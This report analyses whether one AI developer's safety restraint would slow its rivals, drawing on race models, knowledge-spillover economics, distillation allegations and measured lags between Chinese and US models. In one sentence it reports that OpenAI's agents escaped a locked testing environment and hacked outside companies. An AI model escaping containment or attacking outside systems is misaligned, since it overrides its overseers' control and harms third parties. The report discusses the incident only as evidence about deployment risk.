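# Would One Developer's Safety Restraint Slow Its Rivals? How to Judge When Frontier Work Helps Followers

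## The question and what an answer requires

In a technology race, several developers, which may be companies or countries, try to reach the same capability first. The leader is the developer with the most advanced version, and a follower is a developer behind it that can learn from its work. If the technology is dangerous, the leader may choose unilateral restraint, which means stopping or slowing down for safety without any promise from its rivals to do the same.

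Whether one developer's restraint makes anyone safer depends mostly on what its rivals do next. Rivals learn part of what a leader knows through published papers, products they can study, staff who change employers, and news that something works. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, which occurs when knowledge that one developer produces lowers another's cost or time without full payment. A leader that holds back reduces these spillovers, which slows rivals, but it also leaves first place open, which encourages them to speed up. Which effect is larger varies from race to race.

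The problem can arise with any dangerous technology, but most recent models and evidence concern artificial intelligence (AI). Two seemingly incompatible answers about AI were circulating in 2026.

### The overtaking argument and the copying argument

In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading US AI company, replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as its voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. The new version dropped a pledge to stop training a model if the company could not be sure of adequate safeguards. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused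 while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

We call this the overtaking argument. A personal post by an Anthropic insider, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic's old policy had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace development, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* notes that they also held that no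 company could slow down alone.

The July 2026 essay *America First* contrasts this with a claim that some of the same people make in other contexts, that Chinese developers advance largely by borrowing from public American models. If that is true, slowing the American frontier would also slow Chinese followers, and pacing US models alone might slow progress everywhere without a treaty. The essay's evidence for this "copying argument" is thin: a few social-media posts and one independent researcher's rough estimate of what lay behind Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *America First* calls the conclusion speculation and acknowledges that Chinese developers have pioneered techniques that US developers now rely on.

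Part of the conflict arises because Kaplan was talking about restraint by one company, while *America First* is about all the US developers whose models are public. If Anthropic alone stopped, a Chinese follower could keep learning from OpenAI and Google, so the copying argument gives little support to a lone company's pause even if all its factual claims are right.

The rest of the conflict is about what kind of rival the leader faces. An independent developer would build the technology even if nobody else had built it first, while a dependent follower would build it only after another developer's work had lowered the cost. The overtaking argument is strongest when rivals are independent, and the copying argument requires them to be at least partly dependent. Most real rivals fall somewhere in between, so how much they depend on others' work matters more than whether they do at all.

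### What restraint can do to a rival

A rival may stay out if the project is no longer profitable without the leader's help. It may continue more slowly. Or it may carry on and overtake the leader, perhaps spending more than before because it could now take the lead.

A follower can slow down when the leader halts and still overtake it, and treating these outcomes as alternatives causes much confusion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader. In the paper's illustrative calibration, which is a scenario and not an estimate of any country, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to close that gap. The copying argument is therefore right that the follower slows,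 but the follower still catches up, as the overtaking argument holds.

Here, to deter a rival means to cause it to stay out, stop or slow down. A leader can do this by threat. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse one version, in which two countries develop slowly until either speeds up, after which both speed up permanently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of AI races, cites harsher proposals, which would sustain US–China cooperation by threatening sabotage. Any such threat works only if the leader can detect a breach and the rival expects the leader to respond.

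A leader can also deter a rival by withdrawing help. This raises the rival's costs whether or not the rival knows why, so its beliefs about the leader hardly matter. But a leader can withdraw only help it has not yet given. In Gan's model, diffusion continues after the leader halts because the follower can still learn from the whole gap between them, and it fades only as that gap closes. Withdrawing help therefore takes effect late, and it most affects a follower that has almost caught up.

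### Training, release and publication

"Holding back" covers several different acts, and each withholds different knowledge.

Halting publication withholds papers, code and trained parameters, so followers lose the explanation of how a result was achieved. They can still use the product, which is valuable in AI because a developer can train its own model on the answers of another's, a technique called distillation. Halting release prevents distillation and also hides how good the newest system is. (Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, is also a form of publication.) A release halt does not affect the leader's own progress. *America First* presents this as an advantage, because US developers could slow the public frontier, and with it their followers, while advancing nearly as fast internally and so keeping their lead.

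That is an attractive way to manage rivals but a much weaker safety measure, because the dangerous work continues. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that internal capabilities become observable, and begin to create profit and risk, only after a deployment lag. The assumption seems reasonable for observability, but it looks too optimistic about risk after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed, according to Axios, that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

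Halting training is the only one of these acts that stops new knowledge from being produced. It also takes the longest to affect followers. If the leader keeps releasing models it has already finished, followers will have new material until the backlog runs out. Developers can combine these measures. In November 2026, Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

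### Best response and equilibrium

Game theory offers a way to analyze what a rival will do. A best response is the choice that is best for a player given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

Abraham and colleagues apply this to two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, at which it puts less into managing risk. The country that finishes first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. Any acceleration by either country harms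 both by c, the shared damage from a more dangerous system.

This example uses A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Each cell gives the leader's expected payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival: baseline | Rival: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Leader: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the leader keeps to the baseline, the rival gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by not. If the leader accelerates, the rival gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by not. The rival therefore accelerates either way, and so does the leader. Each gets 5, when both could have had 6 by keeping to the baseline. This prisoner's dilemma is a simple version of the overtaking argument, in which a side that holds back alone gets 3 and does not change what the other does.

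This result holds only if accelerating against a restrained opponent gains more than it costs. The gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), here 2, and the cost is c, here 1. If c were 3, the rival would get 5 by accelerating against a restrained leader but 6 by showing restraint too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. It has two equilibria, both slow or both fast, and each side needs to be confident that the other will go slow. In their model, the countries choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choice. If the leader instead moved first and visibly, its restraint would be enough to get the rival to slow down in the coordination game, without threats or withdrawn help, because the rival fears the technology too. Moving first would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rival would accelerate anyway.

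The size of the prize also affects this condition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a frontrunner and a laggard, likewise finds that a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to stabilise. It also finds that confidence about whether superintelligence is achievable encourages racing, and that moderate doubt widens the range of cases in which pausing is rational.

Spillovers enter through x. The table gives a rival that accelerates alone a 75% chance of being first, which assumes that the leader's slowdown doesn't also slow the rival. Suppose the rival relies on the leader's work and its chance is only 55%. Accelerating alone then gains it 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, less than the cost of 1, so its best response to the leader's restraint is to hold back too. It holds back because it is worse at racing without someone to follow, not because anyone has become more frightened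 or more trusting. Abraham and colleagues list second-mover advantage, the benefit a laggard may draw from the first mover's efforts, among the things their model leaves out.

### A race model with no spillovers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an influential early model of AI races, has the same omission. Each of several competing teams has a capability drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

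In a race among n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that reduces its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. The reduction also adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives an equilibrium safety level of μ/(en), or full safety where that exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. More information also increases the risk. For the same two teams, the chance of disaster rises to about 67% if each knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. This matters for publication because rivals who learn a method from a paper also learn how capable its publisher is.

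If one of the two uninformed teams takes full precautions while the other stays at one half, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%. The chance of disaster falls only to about 44%, because the less careful team now wins most of the time. This poor trade helps explain why people who reason from models like this one regard lone restraint as futile.

Restraint looks futile partly because the test for a Nash equilibrium holds the other team's conduct fixed. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens if one team visibly commits to full safety, but the result follows from their equations. The other team's best response is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, since it can now win comfortably while taking less risk. The chance of disaster falls to about 12%, and the careful team wins one time in three. Even in this simplified race, then, restraint can change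 a rival's behaviour, provided that the rival sees the commitment and believes it will last.

The model cannot represent a rival that becomes less capable because the leader held back. It draws each team's capability independently, before any team makes a choice, and it fixes the number of teams. Abraham and colleagues observe that the model leaves out the incentives behind investment decisions. So no team can stay out or slow down for lack of help. Restraint lowers the careful team's score but does not change any rival's capability. If part of a rival's capability came from the leader, a leader that stopped would lower both scores, and the teams might still finish in the same order.

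### The order of the questions

Anyone judging a real case should first ask how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. If almost none does, holding back knowledge deprives the follower of little, and the leader can rely only on threats, agreements and whatever caution its example inspires. If a good deal does, the next question is whether a rival that has not yet started would pay the full cost of going first. For a rival already in the race, the question is whether it would spend more or less. Losing the leader's help may make further spending a poor investment, or the chance to take first place may make it a better one.

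Those answers determine how fast the follower would move on its own, which must be known before estimating how many months a leader could stop or slow down without losing its position. The next question is whose restraint matters. A follower with a second source of help loses little when it loses the first, so the relevant restraint may be that of a whole country's developers. Added measures, such as secrecy, shared safety research or a threat to resume, come last because their value depends on what restraint alone fails to achieve.

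## Measuring how much followers depend on the leader

One way to measure how much a follower depends on the leader is the cost saving, s, which is the share of its stand-alone cost that the follower avoids because someone else went first. If a project would cost a follower $100 million with nobody to learn from, and costs it $60 million with a leader ahead, s is 0.4. The follower only ever spends the $60 million, so the $100 million is always a guess. Researchers have therefore measured quantities related to s, such as what imitators spend compared with innovators, or how many months behind they are.

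### What each channel saves

The easiest help for a follower to get is the news that something works. A developer can then concentrate on one idea instead of spreading its effort over many that may all fail. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release confirmed what researchers had long speculated, that using more computation when answering would bring new abilities. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

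A case from biology suggests how far a team can get when it knows only that a system works and roughly how. AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, using perhaps half as much computing power (compute) for training.

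Publications supply the missing details. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. A published method saves a follower from repeating most of the experiments that led to it, including the failed ones, but the follower still has to pay for its own training.

Rivals learn less about method from a product on sale, but they can check their own attempts against it. If the product is an AI model, they can also use it to do some of their work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, claims that Chinese labs use US models as tools in their own research.

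Distillation saves followers the work of making training data, as well as some of the compute. The term first described training a smaller model on all the probabilities that a larger model assigns to possible outputs. Outsiders get a weaker version because customers usually see only the larger model's text.

With open weights, a follower can skip training a base model altogether. DeepSeek built some of its smaller R1 models on Meta's Llama.

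People who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, but it isn't clear that this helps followers on balance. Epoch AI points out that researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but also from poorer labs and universities to the richest ones. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

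A follower that shares the leader's suppliers does not have to build its own chip industry. Chinese developers train on American-designed chips, which some gain access to by smuggling them or by renting data centres abroad. Anthropic cites a federal prosecution over $2.5 billion of diverted servers. But a follower that depends on the leader's country for chips may depend little on the leading developer's research, and the chips would still exist if that developer stopped training.

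Theft could save a follower nearly all the work of developing a model, because stolen weights don't need to be reconstructed. It also works on models that the leader never releases. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach of a major AI company's systems in which intruders took proprietary data, and other breaches may have gone unnoticed.

### Copying takes research skill

The same news helps some developers more than others. According to a rumour that Epoch AI repeats, Anthropic reproduced the reasoning technique behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement, while other labs took months.

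Such developers differ in what Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who studied innovation in firms, called absorptive capacity, which is the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that a firm builds this ability largely through its own research. Doing research therefore gives a firm new results and also helps it use everyone else's. A firm that stopped doing research and relied on its rivals' work would gradually lose the ability to understand that work.

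Some technologies hardly spread at all, because rivals know they are possible but lack the industrial capacity and manufacturing experience to make them. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have kept their advantage for decades.

AI knowledge spreads more easily, but followers still have to work to absorb it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could use the leaders' results without further work. Followers that distill a leader's model also need a large enough model of their own. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models, the larger ones kept most of its ability, but the small ones did not. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model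 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

The followers that gain most from a leader's work tend to have strong research teams, which also make them the best able to manage without it. This complicates the decision for a leader considering restraint. A large research budget is also poor evidence that a follower works independently, since part of it may go toward learning from others.

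### What imitation cost in older industries

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) is the classic measurement. It covers 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, from firms chosen more or less at random among the major ones in the north-eastern United States. For each product, it compares the imitator's costs with the innovator's, from applied research through plant and equipment to the start of manufacturing and marketing, including the cost of inventing around a patent. It also compares how long each took from the start of applied research to launch. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated the cost and time of imitation.

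Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, a later survey, that imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation on average and took about 70% as long. If imitator and innovator would have spent the same amount working alone, the 65% figure gives an s of about 0.35.

The cost ratio varied so widely between products that the average is little use for predicting any one case. For about half the products, the ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, which would put s above 0.6 or below 0.1. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to know-how from the innovator's specialised experience with related products. Patents did not disclose this know-how, and rivals could not easily get it.

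Those expensive imitations also show why s can't be read directly from the ratio. Suppose a skilled innovator spent $100 million on a product and a less skilled rival spent $100 million copying it. The ratio of 1 implies that the rival saved nothing, but if it would have needed $200 million to create the product without an example to follow, it saved half. The 1981 ratios compare the imitator's spending with the innovator's, while s compares it with what the imitator would have spent without the example, so for a weaker follower s will be higher than the ratio implies. The study's costs also include factories and marketing, which an imitator has to pay for no matter how much it has learned, so the saving on research alone was probably larger than 35%.

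Patents raised the cost of copying patented products by a median of 11%, though the median for drugs was about 30%. Rivals still imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the firm would have had to disclose its secrets. Imitators were also more likely to appear within four years when copying was cheap relative to the original cost.

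The figure of 0.35 is not a safe estimate for AI, because the firms in the study were established companies in the same industries as the innovators, while many AI followers compete with a leader that has ten times their compute.

### How far behind AI followers are

For AI, researchers have mostly measured time instead of cost. They give a follower's model a set of tests, find when the best released model first did as well, and count the months since then to get the leader's raw lead.

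Most of the recent measurements concern Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its own studies, several of which use an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated networks. One of the networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a broader set of tests.

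| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with US models, general index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models with the best models | About 3 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the US frontier, several fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, general index | 4 months on average |
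| AISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the variation. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the same model matched one released five months earlier, but on the long simulated attack it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not the best available at the time. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, though they are closer to real work than the short tasks.

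It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. But over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst reported that the top Chinese models were 3% behind their US rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The 3% figure is based on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A percentage gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, and they may rise slowly near the top of a test.

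The date of measurement also matters, because a follower looks closest on the day it releases a model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it ranked third in the world on one general index. By mid-September newer models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). All these lags are measured between public releases, so they leave out anything the leader had finished but not yet released.

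A model can score well long before it is useful in practice. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the tasks, including coding, that earn Anthropic its revenue. If they are right, the practical lag shrank a great deal between 2025 and 2026, while the measured lag barely changed.

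### What distillation contributes

American developers and officials say that Chinese companies have distilled US models on a large scale. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency described "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation by Chinese developers. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3.

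Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their advances, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, one of the accusers, sells the models in question and campaigns for tighter chip controls and a law against distillation. The most persuasive evidence it cites comes from Chinese sources. A former ByteDance researcher called distillation a shortcut that spares labs from building their own data pipelines, and an article in a state-owned outlet described it as a back door on which Chinese labs depend.

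The claim that distillation happened seems well supported, but its effect is much harder to establish. The quantities were large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Anthropic's Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models.

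The benefits of distillation vary greatly by test. On a mathematics benchmark, small models distilled from R1 matched or beat models trained with hundreds of times more compute, but on graduate-level science questions the gain was equivalent to only several times more compute. There is less evidence across a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat comparable models while using a sixth as much training data, but its developers had made other improvements too. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold compute disadvantage but doesn't close it.

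Even a several-fold reduction in training compute may reduce a follower's total compute only modestly. Suppose a follower working alone would spend a quarter of its compute on the final training run and the rest on experiments. If distillation cuts the compute for the final run to a third and changes nothing else, the follower saves one sixth of the total. If it also makes half the experiments unnecessary, the follower saves more than half. Published estimates mostly cover training efficiency and provide little information about the experiments, which account for most of the spending.

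Chan told the committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to reason well in many settings, and a follower has to build and run that training itself.

*America First* relies on a rough estimate of Kimi K3's origins by the researcher Gavin Leech. He shared it just after the release, when outsiders had had little time to examine the model, and the essay says it is unclear how confident he would be in his figures. The estimate is too weak to support a decision about restraint. More usefully, the essay suggests regularly measuring what proportion of each non-US release derives from the public capabilities of US models.

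Such a proportion would need to be defined carefully, because copied knowledge and a developer's own research multiply each other's effects. Imagine a model that scores 10 when its developer has both, 4 with its own research alone, and 1 with the outputs of American models alone. Removing the outputs lowers the score by 60%, while removing the research instead lowers it by 90%. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 150%, so they can't be treated as shares of the credit. A leader thinking of holding back needs the 60% figure, because it measures how much the follower would lose if the help stopped.

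### Why a short lag does not prove dependence

People often treat the closeness of Chinese models as evidence that they are copies. But an equally able rival working alone would also be close behind. Imagine a latecomer that began its own programme six months after the leader and has progressed at the same pace ever since, learning nothing from it. Imagine also a copyist that does no original research and takes six months to reproduce each release. Every lag in the table above would be the same for both. If the leader stopped, the latecomer would draw level and carry on, while the copyist would draw level and stay there. (A halted leader's catch-up time brings in further complications, which belong with the question of how long it can wait.)

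A follower's lag is better evidence of dependence when considered alongside its resources than on its own. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It is surprising that companies with so much less compute remain within four to eight months of the frontier if they are working alone. This still doesn't identify the source of the help, and more efficient methods or uncounted smuggled chips would produce the same result.

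Traces of copying are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. That suggests its training data contained ChatGPT's answers, but those answers are common on the web, and their presence doesn't show how much the model learned from them. Researchers have also compared models by the words they overuse. Epoch AI is unsure how to interpret this method, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models contain data from DeepSeek's models.

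An uneven pattern of abilities might be more informative, because a copyist should be strong where the leader's answers are easy to collect and weak elsewhere. Kimi K3 fits that description in one respect. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best US models at hacking, despite its high general ranking. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the leading models managed 20 on average. In the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders. The Decoder reads these results as support for the distillation allegations. That is plausible, because the public versions of US models have safeguards that restrict help with hacking and so leave less to distil. But a developer working alone with little compute might also have neglected hacking, or fallen short on long tasks of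 every kind.

When companies on the leader's side study or adopt a follower's original methods, that is evidence of the follower's independent ability. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both published new ways to reduce the compute that a model needs for long texts. After R1 appeared, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it. A company that others study in this way can plainly do research, but it may still rely on the leader for direction. The Chinese contributions that Chan lists mainly improve efficiency, a focus he attributes to the chip shortage. The largest changes in direction, including reasoning models, have come from US companies with the most compute. The best-supported view is therefore that the leading Chinese developers are partly dependent and could continue alone, but more slowly and with more failed experiments, though the evidence does not show how much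 more slowly.

The most direct test is to see what happens when the help stops, and events in the autumn of 2026 nearly provided one. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with such obstacles. In late November, Tom's Hardware put the likely Chinese lag at up to nine months, compared with three to six in September. But the US government had tightened its rules on renting chips abroad around the same time, and Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its releases for that reason. Western developers also released much stronger models, so the gap would have grown even if no follower had slowed down.

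A better version of this test would track the follower's own speed, in index points per month, before and after the cut. It would also compare developers that lost different things. DeepSeek is moving to Chinese-made Huawei chips, so the rental rules should hurt it less than they hurt Zhipu AI. If DeepSeek slowed as much as Zhipu, that would suggest the loss of American outputs was the cause, though switching chips could also cause delays.

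Another test would be a capability that the leader demonstrates but doesn't sell, because a follower can't distil a model it can't access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. If followers matched it as quickly as they had matched earlier public models, that would suggest that access to the leader's outputs matters less than knowing such a model is possible. OpenAI made the comparison harder to interpret by releasing GPT-5.5 to customers in the same month, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. AISI warns that its lag figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

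## Would a rival start if the leader stayed out?

Even if a follower can save a large share of its costs by learning from the leader, it may still be willing to build the technology alone. Its choice depends on how much the technology would cost and how much it would be worth to the follower, and the leader's restraint changes both.

Only rivals that have not yet committed decide whether to start. These include newcomers and existing developers deciding whether to pay for a much larger next generation. A rival that is already competing decides how much to spend, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that it may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

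### A small entry model

The following model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. A rival would have to spend c (not the shared damage c in the earlier payoff table) to build the technology alone. Once the leader has developed it, the rival would have to spend only (1 − s)c, where s is the fraction of the cost saved. The technology is worth v1 to the rival if it comes first and v2 if it comes second, counting everything the rival cares about, including security and prestige. For now, the leader either develops the technology or abstains for good, and the rival has nobody else to learn from.

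If the leader develops, the rival follows when (1 − s)c is less than v2. If the leader abstains, the rival goes ahead when c is less than v1. So restraint keeps out a rival that would otherwise have entered only when both of these hold:

(1 − s)c < v2 and c > v1

Together they require c to lie between v1 and v2/(1 − s). There is room between those two figures only if v2/(1 − s) is greater than v1, which rearranges to:

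s > 1 − v2/v1

The right-hand side is the share of the technology's value that the rival loses by coming second. Restraint can deter the rival only if the rival saves a larger share of its cost by following than the share of value it loses.

Suppose coming first is worth 60 to the rival (v1), coming second is worth 30 (v2), and developing alone costs 70 (c). Coming second halves the value, so the leader's restraint can keep a rival out only if following saves more than half the cost (s above 0.5). If s is 0.6, following costs 28 and leaves the rival a gain of 2, while going first would lose it 10, so restraint keeps it out. If s is 0.4, following costs 42 for something worth 30. The rival would not have followed anyway, so restraint makes no difference to it. An s above 0.5 is not enough for every rival, and this one, with a stand-alone cost of 70, follows only if s is above about 0.57.

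Restraint can even lead a rival to start. If s stays at 0.4 and the stand-alone cost falls to 55, following would cost the rival 33, which is more than second place is worth, but going first would gain it 5.

| Rival (v1 = 60, v2 = 30) | If the leader develops | If the leader abstains | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 70, s = 0.6 | Follows | Stays out | Deters the rival |
| c = 70, s = 0.4 | Stays out | Stays out | None |
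| c = 50, s = 0.6 | Follows | Goes first | Gives the rival first place |
| c = 55, s = 0.4 | Stays out | Goes first | Brings the rival in |

Only the rival in the top row is a dependent follower. The rivals in the bottom two rows are independent developers, even though one of them would save 60% of its cost by following, as much as the dependent follower does. A rival can therefore save a lot by following and still be willing to start without the leader.

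This step is often missing from the copying argument. *America First* suggests that Chinese laboratories may be "racing to keep up" but unable to take the lead if public American models slow down. That follows only if continuing alone would cost them more than first place is worth. There is evidence that leading Chinese developers could continue alone, though more slowly, so they look more like the third row than the first, at least for projects of the present size. If the next generation costs several times as much, some of them could become dependent followers.

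In a winner-take-all race, v2 is zero, so s would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. However cheap copying becomes, no rival would spend money to come second when second place is worth nothing. The leader's restraint therefore cannot keep a rival out, and it may bring one in. Anyone who believes the race will have a single winner can't also argue that holding back would keep new rivals out by denying them help.

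### How much second place is worth

The US government has often described AI in winner-take-all terms. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration's action plan, "Winning the AI Race", for this framing and argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* offers some market evidence. The most popular model on Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose between models, changed nearly every month in 2025. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models, were Chinese.

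These figures show that a developer behind the leader can still win users, but not that it makes money from them. In an example from *Entry*, a textbook chapter on game theory (Rasmusen, 1999), one firm spends 1 on an invention and another copies it at no cost. They sell identical products and undercut each other until neither makes a profit on sales, so the inventor ends up with −1 and the copier with 0. Second place is worthless here even though the market has two suppliers. If AI models are becoming interchangeable, as Asia Society argues, v2 could fall along with prices.

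For a government, v2 also depends on what would happen if it went without the technology while the leader had it. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002), a survey of economic models, describes the standard treatment of two competing firms. A firm that has not adopted a new technology earns less once its rival has, so its gain from catching up is measured from a lower base. That model still assumes that the first adopter gains more than the second, but a country that feared being defenceless might value second place more than first. If v2 were 80, v1 60 and c 70, the country would not start alone, but it would follow the leader even if following were no cheaper. The leader's restraint would then deter it by removing its reason to build, regardless of how much help that restraint withdrew.

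When a rival's decision to start depends on the leader's help, the threshold for deterrence is high. Older studies of American industry imply an average cost saving of about 0.35, at which deterrence would be possible only if second place were worth more than 65% of first. At a saving of 0.6, the threshold would fall to 40%. A leader who knows the saving, s, but has no estimate of the value of second place, v2, can't tell whether its restraint would keep anyone out.

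### Doubt and falling costs

In the model so far, a rival that pays for the project is sure to succeed. But before anyone has built the technology, the rival may doubt that it is possible. Suppose the independent developer, with a stand-alone cost of 50, thinks it has a 70% chance of success. The expected value of first place is then only 42, so it stays out. If the leader then shows that the technology works, the rival can follow at a cost of 20 and gain 10. Its doubt has therefore made it a dependent follower, which the leader can deter by holding back before the demonstration but not afterwards.

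Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018) analyses how such doubt grows. Two firms work on a project in two stages, and the first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution, which wins a reward but lets the other firm start the second stage. In equilibrium, firms disclose early solutions and hide later ones, and a firm that goes long enough without a solution gives up.

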